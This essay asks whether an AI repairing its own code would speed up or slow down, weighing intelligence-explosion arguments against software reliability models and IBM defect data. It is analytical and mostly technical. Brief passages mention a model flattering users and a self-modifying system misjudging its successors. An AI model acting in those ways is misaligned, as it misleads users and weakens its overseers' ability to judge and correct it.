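# Do returns to self-debugging accelerate or diminish for a self-improving AI?

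## The claim that self-repair runs away, and what would test it

In recursive self-improvement, an AI system changes itself or helps build its successor, and so gets better at making the next change. Self-debugging is the part of this process in which the system searches its own code, training and design for faults and repairs those it finds. If every repair also improves the search, the gains could accelerate, and many writers on AI have long expected them to. But for fifty years, engineers who study software reliability have seen searches for faults slow down, because the easy faults are found first.

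### The runaway argument

The idea goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), he expected that people would use a good enough machine to design a better one, and that an "explosion" would then follow. His 1965 argument, which Connolly, Althaus and Skipper quote in *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*, defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design even better machines, and Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. The argument does not require a program that edits its own source code. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) interprets Good as describing feedback in technological development, which people, AI agents and automated tests can carry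 on together.

The picture of an AI rewriting itself comes more from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. Yudkowsky's blog post *Hard Takeoff* (2008) compares the process to investing in bonds. An investor who spends the interest collects the same sum every year, so the total after time t is y = mt. An investor who reinvests the interest earns in proportion to the amount already held, dy/dt = my, so the total grows exponentially, as e^(mt). An AI that uses its improved abilities to improve itself creates the same kind of feedback loop. Yudkowsky expected the real process either to peter out quickly or to run away ("go FOOM"), because only an unusually exact law of diminishing returns would hold it to a pace that people could follow. He did not offer the equation as a forecast. One reader objected that m can take any value, including a small one, so the equation gives no dividing line between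 slow and fast growth.

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy put the claim most strongly in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015). He wrote that software that merely tunes itself soon runs out of "low-hanging fruit", whereas a truly recursive system is "theorized not to be subject to diminishing returns" and makes more substantial improvements over time. This defines such a system without showing that one can exist. Yampolskiy acknowledged that he knew of no working example and that even the possibility was unproven.

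Applied to debugging, the argument needs four premises:

1. The AI has flaws, and some of them limit how well it finds flaws.
2. It can find some of these and repair them, and the repairs hold.
3. Each repair makes it a better finder.
4. The gain in finding ability outweighs whatever makes the remaining flaws harder to find.

Each round yields more than the last only if all four premises hold. The first three are fairly easy to grant. The argument depends mostly on the fourth, which people tend to leave out when they state the argument quickly. The philosopher David Chalmers includes it. Yampolskiy reports his proof that a machine able to build a slightly better machine leads, after enough generations, to superintelligence, and the proof openly assumes that more intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design the next generation. Yudkowsky's bond analogy makes the same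 assumption, since the thousandth dollar earns the same interest as the first, but repairs have no guaranteed rate of return.

A system can feed its gains back into further improvement without accelerating. The essay *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* describes a manufacturer with annual production costs of $10 million that spends $5 million on research and makes its process 3 percent more efficient. This saves $300,000 a year, which the company can put into further research, but recovering the original $5 million takes more than sixteen years, so the loop never speeds up. Yampolskiy gives a software example, in which a program that optimises other programs for speed optimises its own code. To use illustrative figures, the first pass might gain 20 percent and the second 3 percent. After a few more passes there is nothing left to gain, because the rewritten optimiser runs faster but still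 applies the same techniques.

Economists have a precise version of the fourth premise. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) starts from a standard model of innovation, in which the pace of discovery depends on the amount of research labour and the existing stock of ideas. If raising the stock of ideas by 1 percent, with labour held fixed, makes new ideas arrive more than 1 percent faster, the growth rate itself rises as technology improves, without further help. Past estimates for software fall below that threshold unless other feedback loops are added. The test is strict, because if ideas arrived only half a percent faster, each year would still add more than the year before, but the percentage growth rate would fall. In the ordinary sense, returns accelerate when the next unit of effort yields more than the last and diminish when it yields less.

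*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the same contest as one between the boost that stronger AI gives to research productivity and "frontier hardness", the rate at which direct improvement gets less productive as capability advances. In this account, only part of the potential boost survives the development process, and that part arrives after a delay. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a research roadmap for the field, warns that gains over a limited number of generations do not imply sustained acceleration, and that a larger gain in one generation need not shorten the next.

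### A small example of a search

Suppose a company sells a meeting-scheduling program with four defects. A *defect* is a fault that can make a system behave in a way its makers didn't intend. A *failure* is an occasion when a defect causes wrong behaviour, and a defect can go years without causing one. The *finder* is whoever or whatever looks for defects, here a tool that feeds the program 1,000 random bookings an hour and checks each result. The *effort* is the number of hours the tool runs. The *stock* is the defects that are present but not yet found.

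| Defect | Bookings that trigger it | Average search time | Share of all failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting runs past midnight | 1 in 100 | 6 minutes | 99% |
| Name contains an apostrophe | 1 in 10,000 | 10 hours | 1% |
| Series starts on 29 February | 1 in 1 million | 1,000 hours | 0.01% |
| Two bookings arrive at the same instant | 1 in 100 million | 100,000 hours | 0.0001% |

A defect's *detection rate* is the chance per unit of effort that the tool hits that defect. The *discovery rate* is the number of new defects the tool finds per unit of effort. The discovery rate falls even though the tool works just as well as it did at the start, because the defects still in the program are the ones with low detection rates.

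Now suppose there is feedback, because the program also schedules the computers that run its own tests. The leap-day defect has kept half of them idle since the last 29 February, so repairing it doubles the speed of the search, and the third premise of the runaway argument holds. Finding the fourth defect now takes 50,000 hours instead of 100,000, which is still fifty times as long as finding the leap-day defect took. To keep discovery from slowing, the repair would have had to make the search a hundred times faster.

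This arithmetic might not apply to a different sort of finder. A programmer who reads the code may notice a mistake that appears only on leap days as readily as one that appears every midnight, because the rarity of the date does not affect how the line looks. Such a finder has more *reach*, meaning that it finds defects the old one practically could not. Much of the disagreement about self-debugging is over whether repairs to an AI increase its speed or its reach, and by how much.

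### Why the search might slow down

Reliability modellers have long studied the slowdown in the example. Some early models treated all defects as equally likely to cause trouble. The statistician Bev Littlewood assigned each defect its own rate of occurrence, and *Littlewood's model in software reliability* (1995) explains that he did so because larger faults, meaning those triggered more often, produce failures earlier than small ones. Returns can therefore diminish even if the code gets no more complicated, because the search finds the conspicuous defects first. For a finder of fixed ability, this is almost a matter of logic, and the formulas only determine how steep the decline is. This argument doesn't settle what happens when the finder improves between one defect and the next, which is the case Good and Yudkowsky care about.

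In a 2011 essay that Kling quotes in *The Complexity Brake*, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves argued that understanding a natural system more deeply requires more specialised knowledge and more complex theories, so each step is harder than the one before. Their main example was the brain. They wrote that evolution has refined each of its circuits individually, whereas a computer has regular arrays of identical transistors. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, they concluded that human-level AI would not arrive by 2045, because its software required a detailed understanding of the brain, a way of duplicating one, or an equivalent built from scratch.

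That forecast looks much weaker now than it did in 2011, since AI has come a long way through training on data, without a detailed theory of the brain. The brake may still apply to self-repair, though. A large trained network resembles the brain in the way that concerned Allen, because no one designed its parts one by one. An AI that has to understand such a network to repair it may well find each further step harder. But understanding sometimes gets easier. One of Kling's readers pointed to Newton, who simplified a world that had seemed hopelessly complex.

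In *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky considered the objection that intelligence takes "all the easy wins first" and called it a fairy tale. He argued first that natural selection seems to have improved our ancestors' brains at a steady or rising pace, without steeply diminishing returns on the way to human intelligence. Second, if the easy wins do run out, he saw no reason to expect that to happen at or below the human level rather than far above it. The second argument is better, because a law of diminishing returns does not by itself determine where the curve flattens. The first carries less weight for debugging, because selection was building brains up, not working through a fixed stock of faults. Yudkowsky later addressed the rate of return directly in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), from which Yampolskiy reports three possible trajectories, "fizzle", "combust" and "explode".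 Yampolskiy left open whether an advanced system would improve faster because it is more capable, or a new system would because it has more easy gains ahead of it.

The second premise, that repairs hold, is also less certain than it sounds. The US National Academies' *Reliability Growth* (2015), a study of defence systems, found that software under development often does not become steadily more reliable, because fixes sometimes introduce new defects. Yampolskiy describes a worse problem for software that modifies itself. Errors that do no visible harm are very hard to detect, so they can build up over generations until they damage the system's ability to find errors and it misjudges the quality of its own successors.

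### Bugs, learned behaviour and designs that could be better

People use "a flaw in an AI" to mean at least three different things, and the arguments above apply better to some than to others.

An AI system depends on ordinary software, such as the code that prepares its training data, runs the training and serves the finished model to users. A bug in that code is a defect in the traditional sense. If the training program skips every tenth document, for example, an engineer can identify the faulty line and a test can confirm the repair. Littlewood's reasoning applies to such bugs with little change.

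Training also sets the model's *weights*, the large set of numbers that determines how it responds, and it can set them badly. A model might agree with a user whose arithmetic is wrong, even though all the software around it is correct. In 2008, a reader commenting on *Hard Takeoff* predicted that the code of a working AI would be fairly small and already well optimised, while the "mind" would lie in a vast number of learned coefficients, which the AI might have little ability to reorganise. The usual repair is more training, which changes many behaviours at once. Learned errors are also hard to separate from one another. A model that flatters users about their sums, their essays and their business plans could be counted as having one defect or three, so the number of defects found per hour has no firm meaning until someone decides how to count them.

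Finally, a design can work as intended and still be worse than another design. A method that takes an hour where a better one would take a minute will still pass every test for correct results. Finding this kind of flaw amounts to inventing the improvement. The runaway argument has mostly been about such improvements in design. Good wrote of designing better machines, and Yampolskiy's standard for recursive improvement requires a system to engineer a faster type of memory, not just buy more of the old type. The record of software testing therefore bears on their claim only indirectly, because a program contains a finite number of coding mistakes, while no one knows how many better designs there are.

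### Three measures of return

The word "returns" is just as ambiguous, and whether returns accelerate or diminish depends on which of three quantities it refers to. The first is the number of defects found per unit of effort, which in the scheduling program falls from one in six minutes to one in a thousand hours over the first three finds. The second is the reliability gained per repair, or how many failures each repair prevents. This also falls, since the midnight repair removes 99 percent of failures and the leap-day repair removes about one in ten thousand. The third is the capability gained per repair, meaning how much better the system becomes at its work, including the search for further defects. This rises, since the midnight repair adds nothing to the search and the leap-day repair doubles its speed.

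The discovery rate and reliability can also diverge in other ways. If the company gets a bug finder with far more reach, the discovery rate may jump as it finds hundreds of old defects. But if a typical user would have run into one of those defects only once in a century, reliability barely changes.

Capability is the hardest of the three to measure. Yampolskiy doubts that any change is purely an improvement, since a gain in one area usually brings a loss in another, and asks how one would rank a program that is better at chess against one that is better at poker. Some abilities also have an upper limit. A contributor to the forum discussion *Why AI may not foom* notes that a program running at 25 percent efficiency can double its efficiency only twice, and that the choice of algorithms and data structures brings most of the gain, while later changes help less and less. This argument holds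 for speed on a fixed task, but it doesn't limit the range of tasks a system might learn to do.

The runaway claim concerns an AI's capacity to improve itself. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) credits Yudkowsky with defining recursive self-improvement as a gain in this capacity, beyond better performance at tasks. A falling rate of bug discovery does not refute the claim, because fixing each bug found late might greatly improve the AI's ability to find more. A surge in newly found bugs does not confirm it either, if earlier repairs did nothing to improve the system that found them. A fair test would let an AI repair itself, count the bugs it then finds with the same effort as before in fresh code of comparable difficulty, and repeat the cycle several times. Rising counts would show that repairs improve its ability to find bugs. For self-repair to run away, that ability must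 also grow faster than the bugs remaining in the AI's own code become harder to find with each round of repairs.

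## Why discovery slows when the finder does not change

To tell whether repairs speed up a search for defects, we need to know how the search would go without their help. Statisticians have studied searches of that kind since the early 1970s using *reliability growth models*, which describe how failures become rarer as engineers find and remove defects. Most of these models use only the times of the program's failures, not its code. They differ in how quickly discovery slows and whether it ever stops, but in all of them, as normally used, a finder of fixed ability finds fewer and fewer defects for the same effort.

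### Five models of a search

Jelinski and Moranda published one of the earliest models in 1972. In it, a program starts with N defects, and each adds the same amount, φ, to the rate at which the program fails. When a failure exposes a defect, the programmers remove it at once without adding another. Just before the i-th failure, N − i + 1 defects remain, so the failure rate is φ(N − i + 1). Suppose N is 100 and φ is 0.01 per hour. The average wait for the next failure is one hour at the start, two hours when 50 defects remain, and 100 hours when one remains. Every defect is equally easy to hit, so discovery slows only because fewer remain. In this model and the other four, each failure reveals a new defect, so the failure rate equals the discovery rate.

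Goel and Okumoto (1979), in *Time-Dependent Error-Detection Rate Model for Software Reliability and Other Performance Measures*, treated the number of failures as a random count. By time t, the finder has found an average of a(1 − e^(−bt)) defects, where a is the expected total and b is the detection rate of each defect. With a = 100 and b = 0.01 per hour, it finds half the defects in the first 69 hours and half of the remainder in the next 69. The discovery rate, ab·e^(−bt), falls by the same percentage every hour.

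John Musa, an engineer at Bell Labs, and Kazuhira Okumoto dropped the assumption of a fixed total in 1984. In their model, the discovery rate after n finds is λ0·e^(−θn), where λ0 is the starting rate and θ sets how much each find lowers it. If θ is 0.02, the rate halves about every 35 finds. The number of finds by time t is then (1/θ)·ln(1 + λ0θt), which grows ever more slowly but has no upper limit. Yim (2025) explains in *Evaluation of a Foundational Model and Stochastic Models* that this model allows for later repairs improving reliability less than earlier ones, and for users running some functions more often than others.

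J. T. Duane's 1964 power law, which came from work on hardware, puts the number of finds by time t at αt^β. When β is 0.5, doubling the number of finds takes four times the effort. Unlike the other formulas, this one does not always imply a slowdown. Discovery slows if β is below 1, holds steady if β is 1, and speeds up if β is larger, so the engineer has to estimate β from the data.

The fifth model, from Littlewood's *Stochastic Reliability-Growth* (1981), gives each defect its own detection rate. The rates follow a gamma distribution, a skewed bell curve. The expected number of defects found by time t is then N[1 − (c/(c + t))^k], where c and k describe the spread of the rates. The average detection rate of the remaining defects is k/(c + t), which halves by time c. Discovery therefore slows because fewer defects remain and those that do are harder to find.

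### Why the rate can only fall

Miller (1985), in *Exponential Order Statistic Models of Software Reliability Growth*, showed that all five models belong to a single family, and that the slowdown follows from what the family assumes. Give each defect its own detection rate, λ1, λ2 and so on, and let none of these rates change. After effort t, the chance that the finder has still not hit defect i is e^(−λi·t). For as long as the defect remains, the finder hits it at rate λi, so on average it contributes λi·e^(−λi·t) to the discovery rate. Adding up the contributions of all the defects gives:

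discovery rate after effort t = Σ λi·e^(−λi·t)

Every term shrinks as t grows, so the sum shrinks too, regardless of how many defects there are or how widely their rates vary. The formula describes the average course of a search. Actual finds arrive at random, so one week can produce more of them than the week before.

The exponential term comes from random testing. Suppose one input in a million triggers a defect and the tester draws each input independently. The next input has the same small chance of triggering the defect no matter how many have already missed it, so the waiting time is almost exactly exponential. The approximation fails if the inputs follow a pattern, as when a tester works through a program's menus from left to right.

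The formula also restricts how discovery can slow. At any moment, the percentage rate of decline is the average detection rate of the remaining defects, weighted by how much each still contributes to discovery. This average drops as the search finds the easy defects. Discovery might halve in a week, then take a month to halve again, then a year, but these intervals can't come in the reverse order. A search that held steady for months and then suddenly stopped finding defects would not fit the model. Miller proved that the discovery curve meets a stricter condition, called complete monotonicity. He also proved the converse, that any curve meeting this condition could come from some set of fixed detection rates if it falls to zero and implies a finite number of finds in a finite time.

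The proof assumes that the finder and the mix of inputs stay the same, that nobody adds new code, that repairs are clean, and that defects act independently. Repairs are often not clean. Miller also mentions that defects did not always act independently in a NASA laboratory, where a program with two defects sometimes failed more often than the defects would have made it fail separately.

If discovery keeps accelerating, at least one of these conditions must have failed. The finder may have improved, but new code and botched repairs can also speed up discovery by adding defects.

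### What sets the shape of the decline

How quickly the discovery rate falls depends on how detection rates vary among defects, and simple patterns of variation produce the classical formulas. Suppose the defects are ranked from easiest to hardest to find, and each has a detection rate 10 percent below the one before. If the finder finds them roughly in that order, each find removes about a tenth of the remaining discovery rate, as in Musa and Okumoto's model. If the rates instead fall as 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the number of finds grows with the square root of effort, which is Duane's law with β = 0.5. Equal rates give the models of Jelinski and Moranda and of Goel and Okumoto.

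Experiments from the early 1980s support the view that defects cause failures at unequal rates. Nagel and Skrivan debugged the same programs repeatedly, each time starting from the original version with new random inputs. Miller says that the original experiment had two versions of each program and 50 debugging runs. Repeating the runs let them measure how often each defect caused a failure, which can't be measured from a single run. They reported in *Software reliability* (1982) that the rates varied widely enough to invalidate many of the models then in use. The logarithm of the failure rate fell almost in a straight line with the number of defects corrected, matching Musa and Okumoto's formula. A later NASA study of radar-tracking software, *An experiment in software reliability*, found roughly the same pattern and, again, large differences between defects.

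The pattern is not universal. Miller cites IBM data in which the number of design errors at each rate followed an inverse power of the rate, which leads to Duane's law. Nagel found that programs written by different people to the same specification followed the same general pattern, but with clearly different numbers. We can therefore safely predict that discovery will slow for a finder of fixed ability, but how steeply it slows has to be measured for each program, and possibly for each programmer.

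### A program with 1,110 defects

Suppose a program has 10 easy defects, which the finder hits at a rate of 1 a week each, 100 middle ones with a rate of 0.01 and 1,000 hard ones with a rate of 0.0001. At first the easy group adds 10 finds a week to the discovery rate, the middle group 1 and the hard group 0.1, for a total of 11.1. The table shows how the search proceeds from there, calculated with the formula above. The last column shows the total number of defects an analyst would infer by fitting Goel and Okumoto's curve to the number of finds so far and the current discovery rate.

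| Week | New defects found per week | Found so far | Still in the program | Total inferred from the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.1 | 0 | 1,110 | – |
| 5 | 1.1 | 15 | 1,095 | 18 |
| 100 | 0.47 | 83 | 1,027 | 127 |
| 500 | 0.10 | 158 | 952 | 184 |

Over the first five weeks, discovery falls by 90 percent, while the stock of defects shrinks by only 1.4 percent. Almost all of the slowdown comes from removing the easy defects. In the models with equal rates, discovery slows only because fewer defects remain, so they describe this search badly.

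The first tenfold drop in the discovery rate takes five weeks, and the second takes more than four hundred. From week 500 onwards, nearly all the finds come from the hard group, and the rate would take about 120 more years to halve. Anyone who looked at the search in its tenth year would see about five defects found per year and no sign of a decline. The program would still contain some 950 defects, most of which its users will never encounter.

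### Guessing how many defects remain

At week 5, the analyst in this example would report that the program had about 18 defects and that three were left, when 1,095 were left. The estimate rises as the search goes on but stays far too low, and real projects show the same pattern.

In the early 1980s, Littlewood and Sofer, in *A Bayesian Modification to the Jelinski-Moranda Software Reliability Growth Model*, fitted the Jelinski–Moranda model to failure records that Musa had collected from software projects. They used maximum likelihood, a standard method that picks the values of N and φ that make the observed failures most probable. For the project Musa labelled System 3, the estimate of N equalled the number of defects already found at every step from the 25th failure to the 38th. These fourteen consecutive estimates implied that no defects remained, but the program kept failing. The same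 happened in System 40 from the 76th failure to the 99th. For the first 150 failures of System 5, the estimate was infinite. The estimate is infinite whenever a straight line fitted to the successive waiting times does not slope upwards, which can happen by chance even in data simulated from the model itself.

Littlewood and Sofer explain the instability with a graph of the failure rate against the number of repairs. The model predicts a straight line that falls to zero when the last defect is gone. N is the point where this line meets the axis, far to the right of all the data, so a small error in the slope causes a large error in N.

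This explains why the estimates are erratic but not why they are nearly always too low. Littlewood and Sofer attributed the low estimates to the assumption that all defects have equal rates. If early repairs help more than later ones, which they called the "law of diminishing returns" of debugging, the true graph is a curve that starts steep and flattens out. A straight line through the steep part reaches zero much too soon. They tested this idea by refitting the line as more failures came in. If the idea was right, the line should get flatter and start lower each time, and it did in every Musa data set they analysed. This is good evidence that the defects had unequal rates, because they knew of no other explanation for so consistent an effect.

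Better statistics helped only partly. Littlewood and Sofer replaced maximum likelihood, which chooses the single most probable pair of values, with a Bayesian method, which weighs a range of possible values. Its forecasts were better on every data set they tried, but most remained too optimistic because the method still assumed equal rates.

A more realistic model may not recover N either. Miller showed that Littlewood's model, which has a finite number of defects, can produce data almost identical to those from Musa and Okumoto's model, which has an infinite number. Over any limited period of testing, Musa and Okumoto's model may even fit data from Littlewood's model better than Littlewood's own model does. Forecasts of the next few failures can still be reliable, because both models give similar answers in the short run. But a claim that most of the defects are gone depends on the part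 of the curve that nobody has observed. If an AI system searches its own code and finds almost nothing new after a few weeks, the code may have very few defects left or hundreds that the search rarely hits.

### Effort and the calendar

In all these formulas, t stands for effort, but most bug records carry only a date. Musa based his early model on execution time, the time a program spends running, and added a separate model of the debugging process to convert it into calendar time. Managers needed dates, but the regular pattern of failures appeared only when he measured running time. For AI systems, Hong, Lian and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, suggest counting system runs, calls to an algorithm or, for a self-driving car, miles driven.

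Measuring discovery by calendar time instead of computing time can reverse the apparent trend. Suppose discoveries follow Duane's law with β = 0.5, and a company doubles the computing time it spends on testing every year. The number of defects it finds each year then rises by 41 percent, while the number it finds per hour of computing falls by 29 percent. A chart of defects found each year would appear to show accelerating returns, even though returns are diminishing. It is just as easy to mistake a drop in testing for diminishing returns, since bug reports also fall when testers are on holiday.

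The number of bugs found each year grows only as long as spending grows. If the company held its testing budget constant, that number would start to fall at once. A rising bug count is therefore weak evidence that the finder has improved, unless the effort spent finding the bugs is also recorded.

### How well the models match real projects

Musa's seventeen data sets were unusually good for their time because he recorded execution time and collected the data under controlled conditions. Even so, Littlewood and Sofer note that simple statistical tests found a trend towards fewer failures in only a few of them. One possible reason is that real projects break the models' assumptions, since programmers add code during testing and some repairs fail. System 40 improved significantly over the whole record but not within either half, which suggests a sudden change midway, though Musa could not recall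 anything in the testing that would have caused it.

The discovery rate can also look constant while following the formula exactly. In the program with 1,110 defects, the expected number of finds is 24 between weeks 500 and 750 and 23 between weeks 750 and 1,000. No statistical test could distinguish so small a decline from random variation. A short record with no downward trend therefore doesn't show that discovery has stopped slowing. Such a record also can't be used to measure how steep the slowdown is, and a growth model fitted to it will give arbitrary answers.

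Littlewood and Sofer judged the models by their predictions, which is a harder test than fitting a curve to past data. After each failure, they used the data so far to predict the wait until the next one. They then calculated the probability the model had assigned to the next failure coming as early as it did. For a good model, these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. In System 3, the Jelinski–Moranda model's probabilities clustered at zero because it had estimated that the program had no faults left, which made further failures impossible. In System 1, its predictions were reasonable up to about the 90th failure and then, without warning, became much too optimistic.

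Other comparisons have not found a single best model. Abdel-ghaly, Chan and Littlewood (1986), in *Evaluation of competing software reliability predictions*, found that models could give very different answers about the same program. They gave up looking for a model that was best in general and offered ways to choose one for each case. AL-Saati (2020), in *Selecting Best Software Reliability Growth Models*, cites Michael Lyu, who wrote a standard handbook on the subject, as concluding that no model is accurate in all circumstances.

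The largest test on open-source software appears more favourable. Mičko, Chren and Rossi (2022), in *Applicability of Software Reliability Growth Models to Open Source Software*, fitted nine models to 383,788 defects from 88 GitHub projects. They scored each fit by R², the share of the variation in the data that a curve accounts for, where 1 is a perfect match. The average R² was 0.935 for Goel and Okumoto's model, 0.931 for Musa and Okumoto's and 0.963 for Duane's. A log-logistic curve, which allows the discovery rate to rise before it falls, had the highest average, 0.979.

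An R² of 0.93 or 0.96 is weak evidence about whether returns in these projects were diminishing, because the models were fitted to the running total of defects. That total can never go down, and almost any rising curve fits it fairly well. For example, if the total grew with the square root of time, discovery would slow throughout, but a straight line, which shows no slowdown, would still have an R² of 0.96.

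The models also fitted some kinds of project much worse than others. Among the ten database and data-analysis projects, where failures were rare, the average fit for Musa and Okumoto's model dropped to 0.757. Releases with fewer than 20 reported defects had too little data to fit the models, so Mičko and colleagues left them out. They recommend checking for a downward trend before fitting any model, because without one the results may be meaningless.

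Mičko and colleagues did not test predictions, and they warn that a model can fit well but predict badly. They cite an earlier study of five open-source projects in which the Weibull model, a flexible model related to Goel and Okumoto's, fitted the data well but predicted worst of the models compared. Their data also depart from the theory, because GitHub dates bug reports by the calendar, anyone can file one, and new features keep arriving. When a project becomes popular, more people run the software and report bugs, so discovery can rise even though nobody has become better at finding defects.

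*Predicting Software Reliability in Softwarized Networks* (Özkan, Kaufmann et al., 2024) tries to predict the number of bugs in a new release from the code and bug history of earlier ones. The method's accuracy differed between the two open-source networking projects studied. Such forecasts have been useful where a program changes slowly and its engineers keep careful records. *Reliability Modeling for Safety-Critical Software* (Schneidewind, 1997) combines reliability predictions with safety criteria and rules for when to stop testing, and applies them to the Space Shuttle's flight software.

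The classical models fit software that changes every week much less well. Yim studied seven years of outages at machine-learning services that run on billions of devices. The monthly number of outages rose in some periods, fell in others and sometimes levelled off, with most of the improvement coming after the fortieth month. Engineers updated the services daily or weekly, adding defects as well as removing them, so there was no fixed total for a model to estimate. Outages also have other causes, such as mistakes in operating the service. Yim therefore used general forecasting methods that extend past patterns, instead of modelling a stock of defects. For one cause of outages, the best of these methods predicted the monthly numbers up to a year ahead with an error below 6 percent.

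## How much each repair is worth

In ordinary software, late repairs are usually worth much less than early ones and so don't make up for a slowing search for defects. A repair prevents only the failures its defect would have caused, and most defects cause hardly any, so the number of repairs is a poor measure of how much a program has improved.

### Nine IBM products

Edward Adams of IBM published the classic evidence in 1984. Cobb and Mills (1990) reprint his main results in *Engineering Software Under Statistical Quality-Control* and say that he examined every failure report for nine of IBM's most widely used products over several years. The table groups the defects by how long an average customer would have to run the product before encountering each one.

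| Average wait to meet the defect | Share of defects (average) | Range across the nine products | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 years | 33.4% | 31.2–34.3% | 0.8% |
| 1,580 years | 28.2% | 27.1–28.8% | 2.1% |
| 500 years | 18.7% | 17.8–20.4% | 4.4% |
| 158 years | 10.6% | 8.7–12.8% | 7.9% |
| 50 years | 5.2% | 4.4–6.5% | 12.3% |
| 15.8 years | 2.5% | 1.9–3.2% | 18.7% |
| 5 years | 1.0% | 0.3–1.5% | 23.7% |
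| 1.58 years | 0.4% | 0.0–1.1% | 30.0% |

The last column is each group's share of the defects divided by its waiting time, scaled so that the column adds up to 100. Defects that a customer would meet less than once in 1,500 years make up 61.6 percent of the total but cause only 2.9 percent of the failures. Defects that a customer would meet at least once every five years make up 1.4 percent and cause 53.7 percent. Repairing one of these frequent defects prevents, on average, about 800 times as many failures as repairing one of the rare ones. IBM could learn of the rare defects only because so many customers ran the same software. If 5,000 customers use a program for a year, one of them will typically meet a 5,000-year defect.

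The nine products look very similar in how their defects are distributed, but they differ more in the share of failures that the frequent defects cause. By the same arithmetic, the two most frequent groups cause about 70 percent of failures in one product and only about 20 percent in another. Those groups contain so few defects that one or two more can change the reliability of the whole product.

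Adams concluded that once a product had hundreds of months of use, a typical customer did better to install a fix only after running into the problem than to install every fix in advance. Each fix carried its own risk, and Cobb and Mills report that most of the failures Adams traced came from attempts to fix something else.

His data are old and come from one company's mainframes. A contributor to the mailing-list discussion *What do we know about software reliability?* calls the data set tiny, but adds that it is one of the few public ones that record how much customers used the software, because IBM charged by machine use. Calculating what each repair was worth requires that information.

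### When a count of repairs misleads

The value of a typical repair also depends on how the defect is found. Cobb and Mills compare usage testing, which draws inputs at random in the proportions that customers use, with coverage testing, which tries to exercise every path through the code. Usage testing tends to find the defects that cause frequent failures first, while they assume coverage testing is equally likely to find defects that rarely cause failures. By their calculation from Adams's table, usage testing is 21 times as effective per repair at lengthening the time between failures. They were promoting a development method built on usage testing, and real coverage tests may not treat all defects equally, but it is hard to dispute that the typical repair is worth more with usage testing.

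Having an AI read code is closer to coverage testing. Daniel Stenberg leads development of curl, a widely used program for transferring data over the internet. In *curl on OSS-Scanner* (November 2026), he wrote that AI tends to find problems that no user has run into.

Rare defects matter more for security, because an attacker chooses the input and can trigger a 5,000-year defect on purpose. Even so, repairing such defects one at a time may achieve little. In *Security in Open versus Closed Systems*, the security researcher Ross Anderson imagines a program with a million bugs, each of which takes a billion hours to find on average. An attacker needs only one and will find it in about 1,000 hours. A defender who searches for a million hours will find about 1,000 bugs, so there is about a 99.9 percent chance that the attacker's bug is still there.

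Fault counts are misleading for individual parts of a program as well. Fenton and Neil (1999), in *Software metrics*, describe a study of two releases of a large commercial system, divided into hundreds of modules. Almost all the faults found before release were in modules that then caused almost no trouble in use. Fenton and Neil suggest that testers had examined those modules thoroughly and barely tested some of the others. They couldn't check this, because nobody had recorded the testing effort for each module.

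### A worst case for the defects that remain

Engineers rarely know the detection rates of the defects still in a program. *A conservative theory for long term reliability growth prediction* (Bishop and Bloomfield, 1996) gives a limit on the failure rate using only the initial number of defects, N, and the testing time, t.

By Miller's formula, a defect with detection rate λ contributes to the failure rate, on average,

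λ·e^(−λt)

A defect with a very high rate adds little to this, because testing has almost certainly exposed it. One with a very low rate adds little because it hardly ever causes a failure. The worst defect lies in between. Differentiating with respect to λ gives e^(−λt)·(1 − λt), which is zero when λ = 1/t. Substituting that value back gives a maximum of 1/(e·t), where e is about 2.718. No defect can contribute more than this on average, whatever its rate, so N defects together contribute at most

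N/(e·t)

After 1,000 hours of testing, for example, the defect that would add most to the expected failure rate is one that causes a failure every 1,000 hours on average, and it has a 37 percent chance of remaining. If the program began with 100 defects, its expected failure rate is therefore at most 0.037 an hour, or one failure every 27 hours. Doubling the testing time halves this limit.

The actual failure rate is often far below the limit. The program with 1,110 defects in the previous section failed 0.47 times a week after 100 weeks, when the limit was 4.1, and 0.10 times a week after 500 weeks, when the limit was 0.82. It failed less often than the limit because few of its defects had the worst possible rate at any given time.

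The derivation makes the same assumptions as Miller's proof and assumes that programmers repair each defect as soon as it causes a failure. *Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects* (Bishop and Bloomfield, 2002) relaxes the assumption of immediate repair. If programmers remove a defect only after it has caused d failures, the limit rises to N·d/(e·t). Anderson says that, according to Adams, IBM fixed mainframe bugs the eighth time customers reported them. A delay like that would multiply the limit by eight, but the limit would still fall in inverse proportion to testing time. In their 1996 paper, Bishop and Bloomfield reported that their limit agreed with a wide range of industrial and experimental data.

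Demanding reliability targets can require very long testing. To guarantee a 90 percent chance that a program runs for a year without failure, an engineer may need up to 3.7 years of testing for each defect the program started with. A target of one failure in a billion hours could take about 42,000 years per defect.

### The cost of each halving

Bishop and Bloomfield's formula sets an upper limit on the failure rate. *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species* (Brady, Anderson and Ball, 1999) independently derives a similar formula using methods from thermodynamics, and argues that large programs often have failure rates close to the limit. Over a wide range of testing times t, the failure rate is about k/t, where k is a constant for each program.

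The formula follows if every tenfold range of detection rates contains the same number of defects. For example, as many defects would cause a failure every 10 to 100 hours as every 100 to 1,000 hours. Testing finds the defects that cause frequent failures first, and each doubling of the testing time finds the same number of defects, 0.69k. The table shows the results when k is 100.

| Hours of testing so far | Failures per hour | Extra hours to halve the rate | Defects found in those hours | Hours per defect |
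|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 1,000 | 69 | 14 |
| 2,000 | 0.05 | 2,000 | 69 | 29 |
| 4,000 | 0.025 | 4,000 | 69 | 58 |
| 8,000 | 0.0125 | 8,000 | 69 | 115 |

Each halving of the failure rate requires as much testing as all the testing before it. It takes as many repairs as the previous halving but prevents only half as many failures.

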